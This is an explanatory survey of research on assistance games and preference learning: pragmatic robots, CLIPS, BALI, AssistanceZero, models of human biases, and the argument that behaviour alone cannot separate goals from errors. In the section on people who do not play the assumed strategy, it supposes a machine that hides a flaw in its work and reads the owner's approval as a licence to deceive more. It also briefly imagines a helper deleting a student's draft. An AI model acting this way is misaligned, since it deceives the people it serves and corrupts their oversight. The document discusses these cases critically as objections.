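In linguistics, *pragmatics* is the study of how listeners interpret words in context. "Some of the apples are red" usually suggests that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Recent models of this inference start with an imaginary listener who knows only the words' literal meanings and a speaker who chooses words to help that listener.

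Suppose a robot can see a blue mug, a blue glass and a green mug. Its owner is equally likely to want any of them and can say one word: "blue", "green", "mug" or "glass". A *literal* speaker chooses at random between the two words that are true of the object. A *pedagogic* speaker favours words that help the listener find it. The Boltzmann rule can model the pedagogic speaker if the value of a word is set to the logarithm of the probability that a literal listener would pick the right object.

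With beta = 2, the probability of each word is proportional to the square of the literal listener's chance of success. If the owner wants the blue glass, "blue" gives the listener a chance of 0.5 and "glass" a chance of 1. The squares are 0.25 and 1, so the owner says "blue" 20% of the time and "glass" 80%. If the owner wants the blue mug, "blue" and "mug" each leave two candidates, so the owner says each half the time.

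| | Literal speaker | Pedagogic speaker, beta = 1 | Pedagogic speaker, beta = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "blue" when wanting the blue mug | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Says "blue" when wanting the blue glass | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Probability that "blue" means the blue mug | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

A *pragmatic* robot assumes that its owner is pedagogic. When it hears "blue", it brings the mug, because an owner who wanted the glass would probably have said "glass". If the owner is pedagogic with beta = 2, the pragmatic robot brings the right object 87% of the time, compared with 77% for a literal robot that guesses whenever a word is ambiguous.

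If the owner is a literal speaker, both robots succeed 67% of the time. But the pragmatic robot is overconfident, because it gives the blue mug a probability of 0.71 when the true probability is 0.50. That could stop it from asking a question it should ask.

Actions can be pedagogic as well as words. The person making paperclips was pedagogic when she gave up 0.02 to influence the robot. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains that people in an assistance game have an incentive to behave informatively because it makes the robot more helpful.

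### Combining words and actions

An owner who gives an order is usually doing something at the same time, which helps to show what the order means. Suppose a kitchen contains a red tin of tea, a red tin of tomatoes for soup and a green tin of coffee. The owner fills the kettle and says "pass me the red one". If the words and the action are independent once the goal is known, the robot can multiply their probabilities:

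| Goal | Says "the red one" | Fills the kettle | Probability from words alone | From the action alone | From both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Soup | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Coffee | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.09 |

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a system called CLIPS that does this for tasks with many steps. It models a person who has a plan for both players and expects the robot to do its part. The method works as follows:

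1. For each possible goal, a planner computes a joint plan, with Boltzmann-rational choices at each step.
2. If the person speaks, the model assumes that they are mentioning a few important actions from the next part of the plan.
3. A language model estimates how likely the person's actual words would be as a way of expressing those actions.
4. The robot combines this with the probability of the person's own actions to update its probability for each goal.
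5. It takes the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals.

Step 4 leaves out the robot's own actions to avoid a feedback loop. If the robot has been standing still and treats this as part of the person's plan, it will conclude that the person's goal needs no help, and so it will continue to do nothing.

The researchers tested CLIPS in two simulated settings. In the first, a person tries to reach one of four gems, often behind locked doors, and the robot can fetch keys or open doors. "Can you pass me the red key?" is ambiguous when there are several red keys, but the person's route can show which one they need. The second is a virtual home with tasks such as laying a table. If the person puts out three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", the robot has to work out how many to bring.

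Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that CLIPS was significantly more accurate and more helpful than three alternatives: GPT-4V (an OpenAI model that accepts images), a language model that followed instructions literally, and goal inference from only one kind of evidence. Its judgements were also close to those of human raters. GPT-4V is now several generations old, so the comparison is weak evidence that CLIPS would outperform current models.

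CLIPS needs a list of possible goals to start from. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*. Their system, BALI, uses a language model to suggest goals that fit what the person has said and done, then looks a few steps ahead to choose an action. They tested it on 967 simulated cooking sessions, each beginning with two preferences such as "sweet" and "breakfast". The simulated cooks followed recipes of 9 to 31 steps without making mistakes. The table shows the results when the robot had no list of recipes. Where a method was tested with two sizes of language model, the table shows results for the smaller one.

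| Method | Robot's mistakes per session | Top guess correct | Right goal in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with preferences only | 13.1 | 56.4% | 87.3% |
| Inference from dialogue only | 13.4 | 56.7% | 89.8% |
| Actions only | 11.8 | 49.8% | 87.3% |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 57.5% | 98.1% |
| BALI with questions | 4.1 | 75.2% | 98.8% |

Combining words and actions greatly reduced mistakes but hardly improved the robot's top guess. Most of the improvement came from letting the robot ask roughly two questions per session. Some of the reduction in mistakes may also have come from planning, which the first two methods in the table lacked. Outside simulation, the researchers ran only three trials, with members of their own research group.

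### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tried to solve an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. A person builds a house from blocks in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without having seen the plans. There are so many possible goals because the grid measures 11 by 10 by 10 and each cell can contain any of ten block types, including air. Both players gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose 1 point for each mistake.

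The researchers first needed a model of the person. For the comparison below, they used imitation learning to train a network to build a given house. Their best human model combined imitation with a search through possible future moves. Both models draw on evidence of how people play instead of assuming that they plan nearly optimally. Once the human model is fixed, training the assistant becomes an ordinary but difficult planning problem with a hidden goal.

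PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, could build houses when given the goal but was nearly useless without it. If an assistant's guess about a block is right with probability p, the guess earns 2p − 1 points on average, which is negative when p is below one half. Most guesses are wrong early in training, so the assistant learns to build little or nothing and never gets the practice it needs to guess better.

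AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero, a game-playing program that uses a neural network to guide a search through future moves. AssistanceZero's network also predicts the person's next action and the reward from each action. The table shows average results over 1,000 houses that were not in the training data.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
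|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated person took 21% fewer actions and the pair completed more of the house. After training, the network helped just as well without the search as with it.

AssistanceZero did much better, with both the simulated person and real people, than an assistant trained in roughly the way developers train language models, by pretraining followed by supervised fine-tuning. Participants in the user study needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They rated it considerably more helpful than the fine-tuned assistant and nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case, it built the walls too high, then removed the extra blocks itself after the player removed just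 one.

This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a very large number of goals. However, the scoring rule was simple and known in advance, so the assistant had to discover only the plan of the house. The human model also chose its actions based on the goal and the current state of the building, without accounting for what the assistant might believe. The assistant could therefore learn from it only to the extent that its learned behaviour happened to be informative.

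### Learning to coordinate

Two papers from 2026 study how a person and a machine might come to understand each other's signals.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a game that repeats for T rounds. In each round, the person has a preference and takes an action, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The players start with no shared language. With ten possible preferences, ten human actions and ten responses, there are 10^20 pairs of strategies.

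The researchers measure how far the players fall short of a fraction α of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned:

regret = α × (best possible total) − (total the players earned)

They give efficient learning algorithms for both players with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant strategies, regret grows only as T^(1/2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds would be 0.1 without the code and 0.01 with it. If a widely held conjecture about computation is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction above 63%.

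These guarantees also require the person to follow an algorithm, which plans for both players and rarely changes its plan, so the assistant has time to adapt. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, which is usually not available in goal inference.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) look for games in which a single action can reveal the goal. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person wants either two blocks at the side (the side shape) or one at the side and one on top (the mixed shape). Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. The person moves first.

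Suppose the robot thinks the side shape has a probability of 0.2, and the person puts a block at the side. A literal robot assumes that the person ignores it. Someone who wants the side shape would always make this move, and someone who wants the mixed shape would make it half the time, so

P(side shape) = (1 × 0.2) / (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.33

The robot still assigns the mixed shape a higher probability, so it puts its block on top. If the person had started with the top, the robot would have assigned the mixed shape a probability of one. A person who wants the side shape therefore cannot get it, and the same is true whenever the robot's initial probability for the side shape is below one third.

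The pragmatic robot models how a person would act if they expected a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. Someone who wants the mixed shape would do better to start with the top, because the robot can then infer the goal. With a robot beta of 1, starting at the top earns an average of 1.76 points, compared with 1.32 for starting at the side. Someone who wants the side shape would still start at the side, so the first block identifies the goal, and a person who plays this way can get either shape.

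Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one such round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies if each goal has its own signal and the person gives up nothing by signalling. The paperclip game fails the second condition, because the person had to give up 0.02. The proof also requires perfectly rational players. If the person's beta is 5, the block at the side raises the probability of the side shape to only 0.71. If beta is 2, the probability reaches only 0.42, and the robot builds the wrong shape. The researchers tested the method by calculation, without human participants.

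### What the players must know

The basic game assumes that both players start with the same probabilities for the possible goals, and that each knows this. The assumption fails when an owner forgets about the blue glass and thinks "the blue one" is clear, while the robot still has two objects to choose between.

The person must also know the goal and want the robot to achieve it. This leaves out people who are still making up their minds and people who are testing or teasing the robot. Most of these methods also assume the goal stays the same throughout the task, though Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow it to change from round to round. In his interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell said that the real situation involves many people, changing goals and much missing information.

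Finally, the machine must know how the person chooses signals. The best pair of strategies in the original game is the one the players would choose if they could coordinate perfectly before the person learned the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that nobody can program both players this way, but suggest that the solutions might help train people to teach better.

### When the person doesn't play the assumed strategy

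An early objection to assistance games concerns this last assumption. A machine that solves the game exactly expects the person to play the best possible strategy for their goal. It may know from experience that the person will do something else, but it still interprets their behaviour as if it were optimal. Random slips do little harm if the machine allows for them. Three other kinds of behaviour are more troublesome:

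- The person can't work out what to do. Suppose an owner gives up on setting the oven timer because the instructions are baffling. The machine assumes that anyone who wanted the timer would have managed to set it, so it concludes that the owner doesn't want it and offers no help.
- The person's choices depend on the options. Suppose an owner picks coffee when offered coffee or cocoa, but most often picks cocoa when tea is available as well. If offering three drinks takes a little more effort, the machine offers only coffee and cocoa, and becomes confident that coffee is the favourite.
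- The machine can fool the person. Suppose it hides a flaw in its work and the owner approves. If the machine expects people who dislike deception to see through it and approve only 1% of the time, and people who like it to approve 99% of the time, a single approval raises the probability that the owner likes being deceived from 0.50 to 0.99.

In the last case, the machine would deceive the owner more often, and each approval would make it more certain that it was right to do so.

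One reply is to drop the assumption of optimal play. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the full game may assume people have more strategic skill than they do, and Laidlaw and colleagues replace the ideal player with a model trained by imitation. With a realistic model of deception, the machine would predict that a fooled owner will approve whether or not they like being deceived, so approval would leave the probability at 0.50. This answers the objection if the model is right, but someone still has to find out how people with each goal behave, including in situations the training data don't cover.

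In the interview, Hadfield-Menell regards assistance games mainly as a tool for analyzing how well any human strategy works with any robot strategy. Biology, training and upbringing limit the human strategy, he says, and the designer can't choose it. On this view, the optimal pair of strategies is only one of many worth studying, and a good robot should work with a wide range of people.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives the person more control even if its model of the person is wrong. Their block example shows what this control is worth and what it costs. If 20% of people want the side shape and the robot knows this, the chances of building the right shape are as follows:

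| | Person ignores the robot | Person signals the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot does worse with people who ignore how it interprets them, because half of those who want the mixed shape happen to start at the side and get the wrong result. But these people can learn to start with the top, whereas people who want the side shape have no way to get it from the literal robot. The case for the pragmatic robot is therefore strongest when people use it often enough to learn how it interprets them.

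## Modelling people's errors and biases

A robot that models people as acting optimally, apart from random slips, will misread anyone whose mistakes follow a pattern. If someone smokes every day but regrets it and wishes they could stop, a Boltzmann model can accurately predict that they will smoke tomorrow and still wrongly infer that they value smoking. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use this example to argue that the human model should include people's systematic errors. The learner can then attribute the smoking to temptation and infer the person's goals from other evidence.

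### The walker who ended up at the doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues keep the Boltzmann rule but apply it to a person who can be mistaken and inconsistent. The person plans according to what they believe, so they may walk to a closed shop if they think it is open. They may also discount the future *hyperbolically*, meaning that a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + k × d) of its value, where k measures impatience. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so the person prefers $100 today. The preference reverses when both rewards are 30 days further away, because $110 after 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 after 30 days as $3.23. The person therefore plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes their mind when day 30 arrives.

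A *naive* planner assumes that their future self will want what they want now, while a *sophisticated* planner predicts that their preferences will change and plans around it.

In the main example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. This makes no sense for an optimal planner. If she wanted the café she should have walked on, and if she wanted a doughnut she should have gone to another branch, which was nearer to where she started. But it makes sense for a naive planner. Suppose that k is 1, that a doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and −4 one step later, and that the café is worth 6 on arrival and another 6 one step later. Without discounting, the café is worth 12 and the doughnut 6. With discounting, the values depend on where Alice is standing:

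| | From the start | At the door of the shop on the route |
|---|---|---|
| Café | 1.27 (8 steps away) | 3.50 (2 steps away) |
| Nearer doughnut shop | 1.10 (5 steps away) | – |
| Doughnut shop on the route | 0.93 (6 steps away) | 8.00 (already there) |

Alice's route also limits what her preferences could be, by the same arithmetic. If the doughnut's values stay fixed and the café's two rewards are equal, the café must be worth between about 10.4 and 27.4 in total. If it were worth less, she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and if it were worth more, she would have kept walking. So she prefers the café, but not overwhelmingly.

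The learner in the paper does this by listing combinations of preferences, beliefs, planner type, k and beta, calculating how likely each makes the observed walk, and applying Bayes' rule. For Alice, it infers either that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive and likes the café somewhat better. A second walker, Beth, takes a long route to the café that avoids the tempting doughnut shop. She may be a sophisticated planner. But if a noodle shop on her route is closed, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. The learner keeps both explanations until further evidence favours one.

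A learner that models time inconsistency can infer a preference for the option someone chooses less often. In one set of three walks, the walker ends up at a doughnut shop twice and reaches the café once, by Beth's route. The learner gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café. A model that leaves out time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the café trip as noise.

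To check whether such inferences are plausible, the researchers asked people to make them. In the first experiment, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had seen earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to or avoiding temptation. In the second, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and plain preferences were more common explanations than temptation, and the model's three leading explanations for each walk matched people's. In the third, 50 people judged the set of three walks, and 54% (±7 points) inferred a preference for the café.

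That last figure is hard to distinguish from an even split, though it counts against the idea that people simply assume the walker prefers the most frequent choice. None of the experiments could show that the inferences were correct, because the walkers were invented and had no true preferences. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

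### Learning the planner from data

A hand-built model covers only the biases its designer thought of. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student made the common error of underestimating the work. A learning system that models only hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. A machine designed to help could then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

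The researchers tried to learn the *planner*, the process that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Its layers imitate value iteration, a standard method that calculates the value of each state by repeatedly looking one step further ahead. Training can either hold the rewards fixed and adjust the planner until it reproduces what the person did, or hold the planner fixed and adjust the rewards.

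Behaviour alone can't determine both at once, for reasons that the next section explains, so the researchers added an assumption in each of two settings:

- **Some rewards are known.** The network first learns the planner from 7,000 policies whose rewards it receives. It then infers the rewards behind another 1,000.
- **The person is close to optimal.** The network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal planner. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies from the real demonstrator.

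Both settings also assume that a person plans the same way in every task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably use different shortcuts for different tasks.

The tests used random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty and moves sometimes slipped sideways. The six simulated demonstrators were an optimal planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, one that was overconfident that its moves would go as intended, and one that was underconfident. Each also had a noisy version that chose its moves by the Boltzmann rule. The score is the true reward a machine would earn by planning perfectly for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The table averages the published results over the two groups of six.

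| Method | Demonstrators without noise | Noisy demonstrators | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal person | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann-rational person | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learned planner, person close to optimal | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner that assumes an optimal person | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

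Among the networks, learning the planner worked better on average than either fixed assumption. But a network only approximates planning, and when the demonstrator was optimal, the exact planner recovered 98.1% of the possible reward, compared with 86.9% and 88.5% for the two learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximation is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

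Their figures support that conclusion only for demonstrators without noise. With these demonstrators, the exact planner did best even when it wrongly assumed the demonstrator was unbiased, apparently because most of them still ended up somewhere rewarding. With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner's average fell by half, and it recovered only 8.7% from one whose only fault was Boltzmann noise.

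The results also depended heavily on assuming that people are close to optimal. Without the initial training on an optimal planner, the second method scored 2.6%. All the demonstrators were simulated, and each provided far more data than anyone could collect from one person.

### When a bias reveals more than rationality

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that biased people's goals can be easier to infer than rational people's, provided the learner knows their bias.

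In the paper's main example, a simulated driver changes lanes in traffic. The driver has one of four possible reward functions, each giving a different weight to speed. Drivers who plan seven steps ahead merge between the same two cars whatever their reward, so an observer learns almost nothing about how much they care about speed. Among drivers who plan only three steps ahead, those who care enough about speed swing out to overtake the car in front, because they don't look far enough ahead to see that overtaking isn't worth it, and the others merge.

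The researchers measured how much watching each driver reduced an observer's uncertainty about the reward. With four equally likely rewards, the observer started with 1.39 nats of uncertainty. Watching the far-sighted driver reduced it by 0.004 nats, and watching the short-sighted driver reduced it by 0.70, about as much as narrowing four possibilities down to two.

Behaviour is informative about a goal only if it varies with the goal, and optimal behaviour sometimes doesn't. Chan and colleagues prove that in some decisions a perfectly rational person reveals nothing about the reward, while a Boltzmann-rational person's choice probabilities reveal it completely. For example, someone who never errs takes tea over coffee every time, whether they prefer it by 0.1 or by 3. A Boltzmann-rational person with beta = 1 takes tea 52% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so with enough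 choices an observer could work out how strong the preference is.

One study compared rationality with eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control, in 20 small random worlds. After 30 observed steps, every kind except a distorted sense of gains and losses could reveal more about a person's goals than rationality did. That result is for each bias at its most informative strength, and many other strengths made inference worse. The advantage also depends on knowing the bias, since a learner with the wrong model of the person can do worse than one that makes no inference.

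Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to demonstrate short-sightedly to help a robot learn. In the driving example, the informative driver leaves the road to overtake, so such demonstrations would be safer in a simulator.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reports a related effect for yes-or-no decisions made with incomplete information. Someone deciding whether to throw away milk that may have gone off risks either wasting good milk or drinking bad milk. Nearly everyone keeps a clearly fresh carton and throws away a clearly sour one, but a person's choice about a doubtful carton shows which mistake they mind more. The paper proves that greater uncertainty makes such preferences easier to identify. With enough uncertainty, a learner can identify them exactly even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

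### People who are still learning

The models so far describe people whose way of choosing doesn't change. But a new subscriber to a film service may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers. Their early choices show what they were curious about but may reveal little about what they enjoy.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, show that watching someone learn can be more useful than watching an expert. In their example, a person can take either of two actions, one of which usually produces an apple and the other a banana. In the extreme case, each action produces either fruit half the time. An expert knows that the choice makes no difference, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they prefer. A beginner doesn't know this, so if their first try produces a banana, they probably like bananas if they repeat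 the action and probably don't if they switch.

Suppose the beginner values the fruit they like at 1, the other fruit at −1, and an untried action at 0. If they expect an action to give the same fruit as it did the first time and choose with beta = 2, the calculation is the same as for the coffee drinker. An observer who starts at even odds and sees the beginner repeat the action after getting a banana becomes 88% sure that the beginner likes bananas.

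This inference requires the observer to see the results and know how the person learns from them. Giles and Chan assume that the beginner keeps a running estimate of each action's value and chooses by the Boltzmann rule. They ran simulations in a small grid with 25 possible reward functions but did not prove a general theorem. Beginners were more informative than experts when beta was 2, and less informative when it was 10.

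When a machine assumed that a beginner was an expert, the probability it assigned to the true reward barely rose above its starting value of 4%, even after 181 demonstrations. It did better when it assumed the person was still learning, even with some details of the learning rule wrong. Researchers therefore have a practical reason to let people practise before recording them.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about a person's preferences without seeing the person's rewards or knowing exactly how the person learns, and prove results under two different assumptions.

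The first is that the person has *no regret*, meaning their average shortfall from the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero. The observer can then keep predicting that the person's latest action is the best one. For a single repeated decision with rewards between 0 and 1, these predictions lose at most 1 point more in total than the person. If the person has lost 100 points over 10,000 choices, the observer's predictions have lost at most 101, or about 0.01 per choice.

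But the observer may never learn anything else about the reward. As in ordinary IRL, someone who always drinks tea might have no preference among drinks. No algorithm can rule that out from the choices alone, so the error in the inferred reward may not shrink, however long the observer watches. That error matters when the options change, such as when the tea runs out.

The second assumption is that the person chooses by the Boltzmann rule and that their estimates of the rewards become accurate over time. The observer counts how often the person takes each action and converts the frequencies into differences in reward, as maximum-entropy IRL did with the four recordings of coffee and tea. Early choices distort the counts but matter less as choices accumulate. If the person's total estimation error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's total error grows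 at nearly the same rate, so the average error shrinks. This works because a Boltzmann-rational person keeps choosing inferior options occasionally, and how often they do so shows how much they dislike them. The observer needs to know beta, and the guarantee weakens when the person rarely chooses some options. The paper contains no experiments, and it acknowledges that the Boltzmann model still assumes the person will eventually estimate every value perfectly.

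### A different beta for each comparison

A language model's designer could try to detect people's biased judgements without modelling the bias. In one experiment, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and judged which was more probable: that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and a feminist. Most chose the second, although it can't be more probable than the first. Training a model on such choices would teach it to make the same mistake.

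Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, reduce the influence of these choices by giving each comparison its own beta:

beta = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias. Beta falls substantially once D reaches the threshold θ, and k sets how sharply it falls around that point. For example, if k is 10 and θ is 0.5, a comparison with a D of 0.1 gets a beta of 0.98, and one with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02. If the reward model scores both answers equally, the first comparison changes the scores about 50 times as much as the second. Because D depends on the answer chosen, a correct answer to the Linda problem still gets full weight.

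The researchers tested the method on multiple-choice questions about cognitive biases. They paired a correct answer with a biased one and marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. On the larger dataset, with 2,900 test questions, the language model Mistral 7B gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training. Ordinary training with beta fixed at 1 reduced that to 1.8%, while training with a variable beta raised it to 67.6%. The variable beta also did better than the fixed one when the researchers changed the share of biased labels. On a smaller dataset, with 21 test questions, the trained model did better than the original, but not significantly.

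Much of the method's success depends on the language model that estimates D. Accuracy improved by more than 80 percentage points for each of the 21 biases that this model detected at least 85% of the time, and by no more than 1 point for the four that it detected less than 55% of the time. The researchers constructed the biased preferences themselves instead of collecting them from evaluators. The questions had known correct answers, and the researchers also used correct answers to choose k and θ. It is less clear how a designer would tune the method for matters of taste, where there are no correct answers to use.

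The method also uses less information than the model of Alice's walk. Beta never falls below zero, so a suspicious choice is still treated as evidence for whatever the person chose, only weaker. A model of the bias could treat the same choice as evidence for something else. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a machine decide which of people's stated preferences to trust risks paternalism, and defend the method by arguing that it targets well-documented errors.

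### Language models as models of people

A designer could use a language model as the whole human model, prompting it to estimate how likely a person with a given goal is to take a particular action. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human error, and often make similar errors themselves. For goal inference, though, a model that matches people's average behaviour can still give the wrong probability for what a particular person did next.

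*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared 110 people with two older models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on tasks that repeated the same choice 100 times. In one task, the safe option always gave 0 points, while the risky one gained 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points the other 10%. The risky option loses on average, but people chose it 71% of the time, as if they gave too little weight to the rare loss. The models chose it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and how it received the history of earlier rounds.

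The models and people responded differently to losses, however. After a loss, the models avoided the risky option on the next trial and then largely went back to it. People were most willing to take the risk again three trials after the loss, and then gradually became more cautious. Across four tasks, choosing whichever option had the highest payoff on the previous trial matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices, but only 67% of people's.

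Newer models show a similar gap in a different kind of choice. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Each question could include a cue presenting the purchase as a treat or a practical necessity. According to the theory of human choice they tested, people care more about quality and less about price when a purchase is a treat. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the better product when the purchase was a treat, the direction the theory predicts.

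The researchers then varied prices and quality to see why. For the ten models that allowed this analysis, only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both predicted changes. Another 12% showed the opposite of both, and the rest showed only one. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned step by step reliably behaved more like people. An assistant that relied on such a model might correctly predict that its owner will buy expensive jam as a treat, but misjudge whether they would still buy it after a price rise.

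Both studies tested the models' own choices. The first compared them with the choices of human participants, and the second with a theory of human choice. A model that chooses differently from people might still predict their choices well if asked to, just as a careful shopper can predict a friend's impulse purchases.

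## The argument that behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors

Each way of modelling people's errors needs something beyond observed behaviour, such as a few known rewards or the assumption that people are close to optimal. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that this is true of any method. If a machine assumes nothing about how people err, their behaviour fits every possible goal, however much of it the machine observes. The paper also argues that preferring simple explanations, which helps with many other learning problems, doesn't solve this one.

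### Five explanations of the same coffee

The argument splits a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all their reasoning, habits and biases. The planner's output is the person's policy, π:

p(R) = π

A planner and a reward are *compatible* with a policy if together they produce it. Armstrong and Mindermann make the learner's task as easy as they can by giving it full information about what the person would do in every situation and what each action leads to. The learner only has to pick the right planner and reward from the compatible pairs.

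Suppose a person makes coffee every morning and every evening, then lies awake at night. Most observers would say that this person likes coffee in the morning, would be better off with herbal tea in the evening, and makes the evening coffee out of habit. This is the explanation in the first row of the table, but the explanations in the other four rows predict exactly the same behaviour.

| Explanation | What the planner does | Morning reward (coffee, tea) | Evening reward (coffee, tea) | What a machine would serve to maximise the reward |
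|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Picks the better drink in the morning, and coffee in the evening whatever the reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Coffee, then tea |
| Rational | Picks the better drink | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Coffee, then coffee |
| Anti-rational | Picks the worse drink | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Tea, then tea |
| Indifferent | Makes coffee whatever the reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Anything |
| Habit, negated | Picks the worse drink in the morning, and coffee in the evening whatever the reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Tea, then coffee |

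The same constructions work for any policy. The rational pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The anti-rational pair reverses the sign of the reward, and its planner picks the action with the lowest. The indifferent planner contains the whole policy and ignores the reward, so the reward can be zero everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann call these three pairs *degenerate*. The last row instead turns any compatible pair into its opposite by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back.

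A milder version of this ambiguity arises between two established fields. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares IRL with the methods economists use to estimate preferences from choices. Both arrive at the formula behind the Boltzmann rule, but they can interpret it differently. If someone takes coffee on 88% of mornings and tea on the rest, a Boltzmann model treats the tea as a mistake. The economists' model assumes that the person always chooses the best option, sometimes for reasons the observer can't see, such as a sore throat. A machine built on the Boltzmann interpretation would serve coffee every day, while the economists' interpretation implies that tea was the right drink on some mornings.

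### The no-free-lunch theorem

The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because the indifferent planner produces that policy whatever the reward. Researchers call results like this "no free lunch" theorems because they show that a learner can't learn without assumptions about the problem.

In terms of Bayes' rule, the learner needs the probability of the policy given each reward:

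P(policy | reward) = Σ P(policy | reward, planner) × P(planner)

The sum runs over all planners, so the learner must decide how probable each planner is before it can calculate the sum. If it treats them all as equally probable, observing the coffee drinker doesn't change the probabilities it assigns to the rewards. The coffee drinker has four possible policies, one for each combination of morning and evening drinks. For each reward in a finite list of candidates, exactly a quarter of all possible planners produce "coffee, then coffee", so the likelihood is 0.25 for every reward.

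Caution offers only limited protection. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever a machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. If a drink can be worth anything from −1 to 1, a machine that serves coffee could lose 2, because coffee might be worth −1 and tea 1. A machine that tosses a coin to choose between them would lose at most 1 on average, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller loss.

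Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that facts about what is don't by themselves establish what ought to be. The policy describes what the person does, and the reward is meant to show what a machine ought to bring about.

### Why more environments do not help

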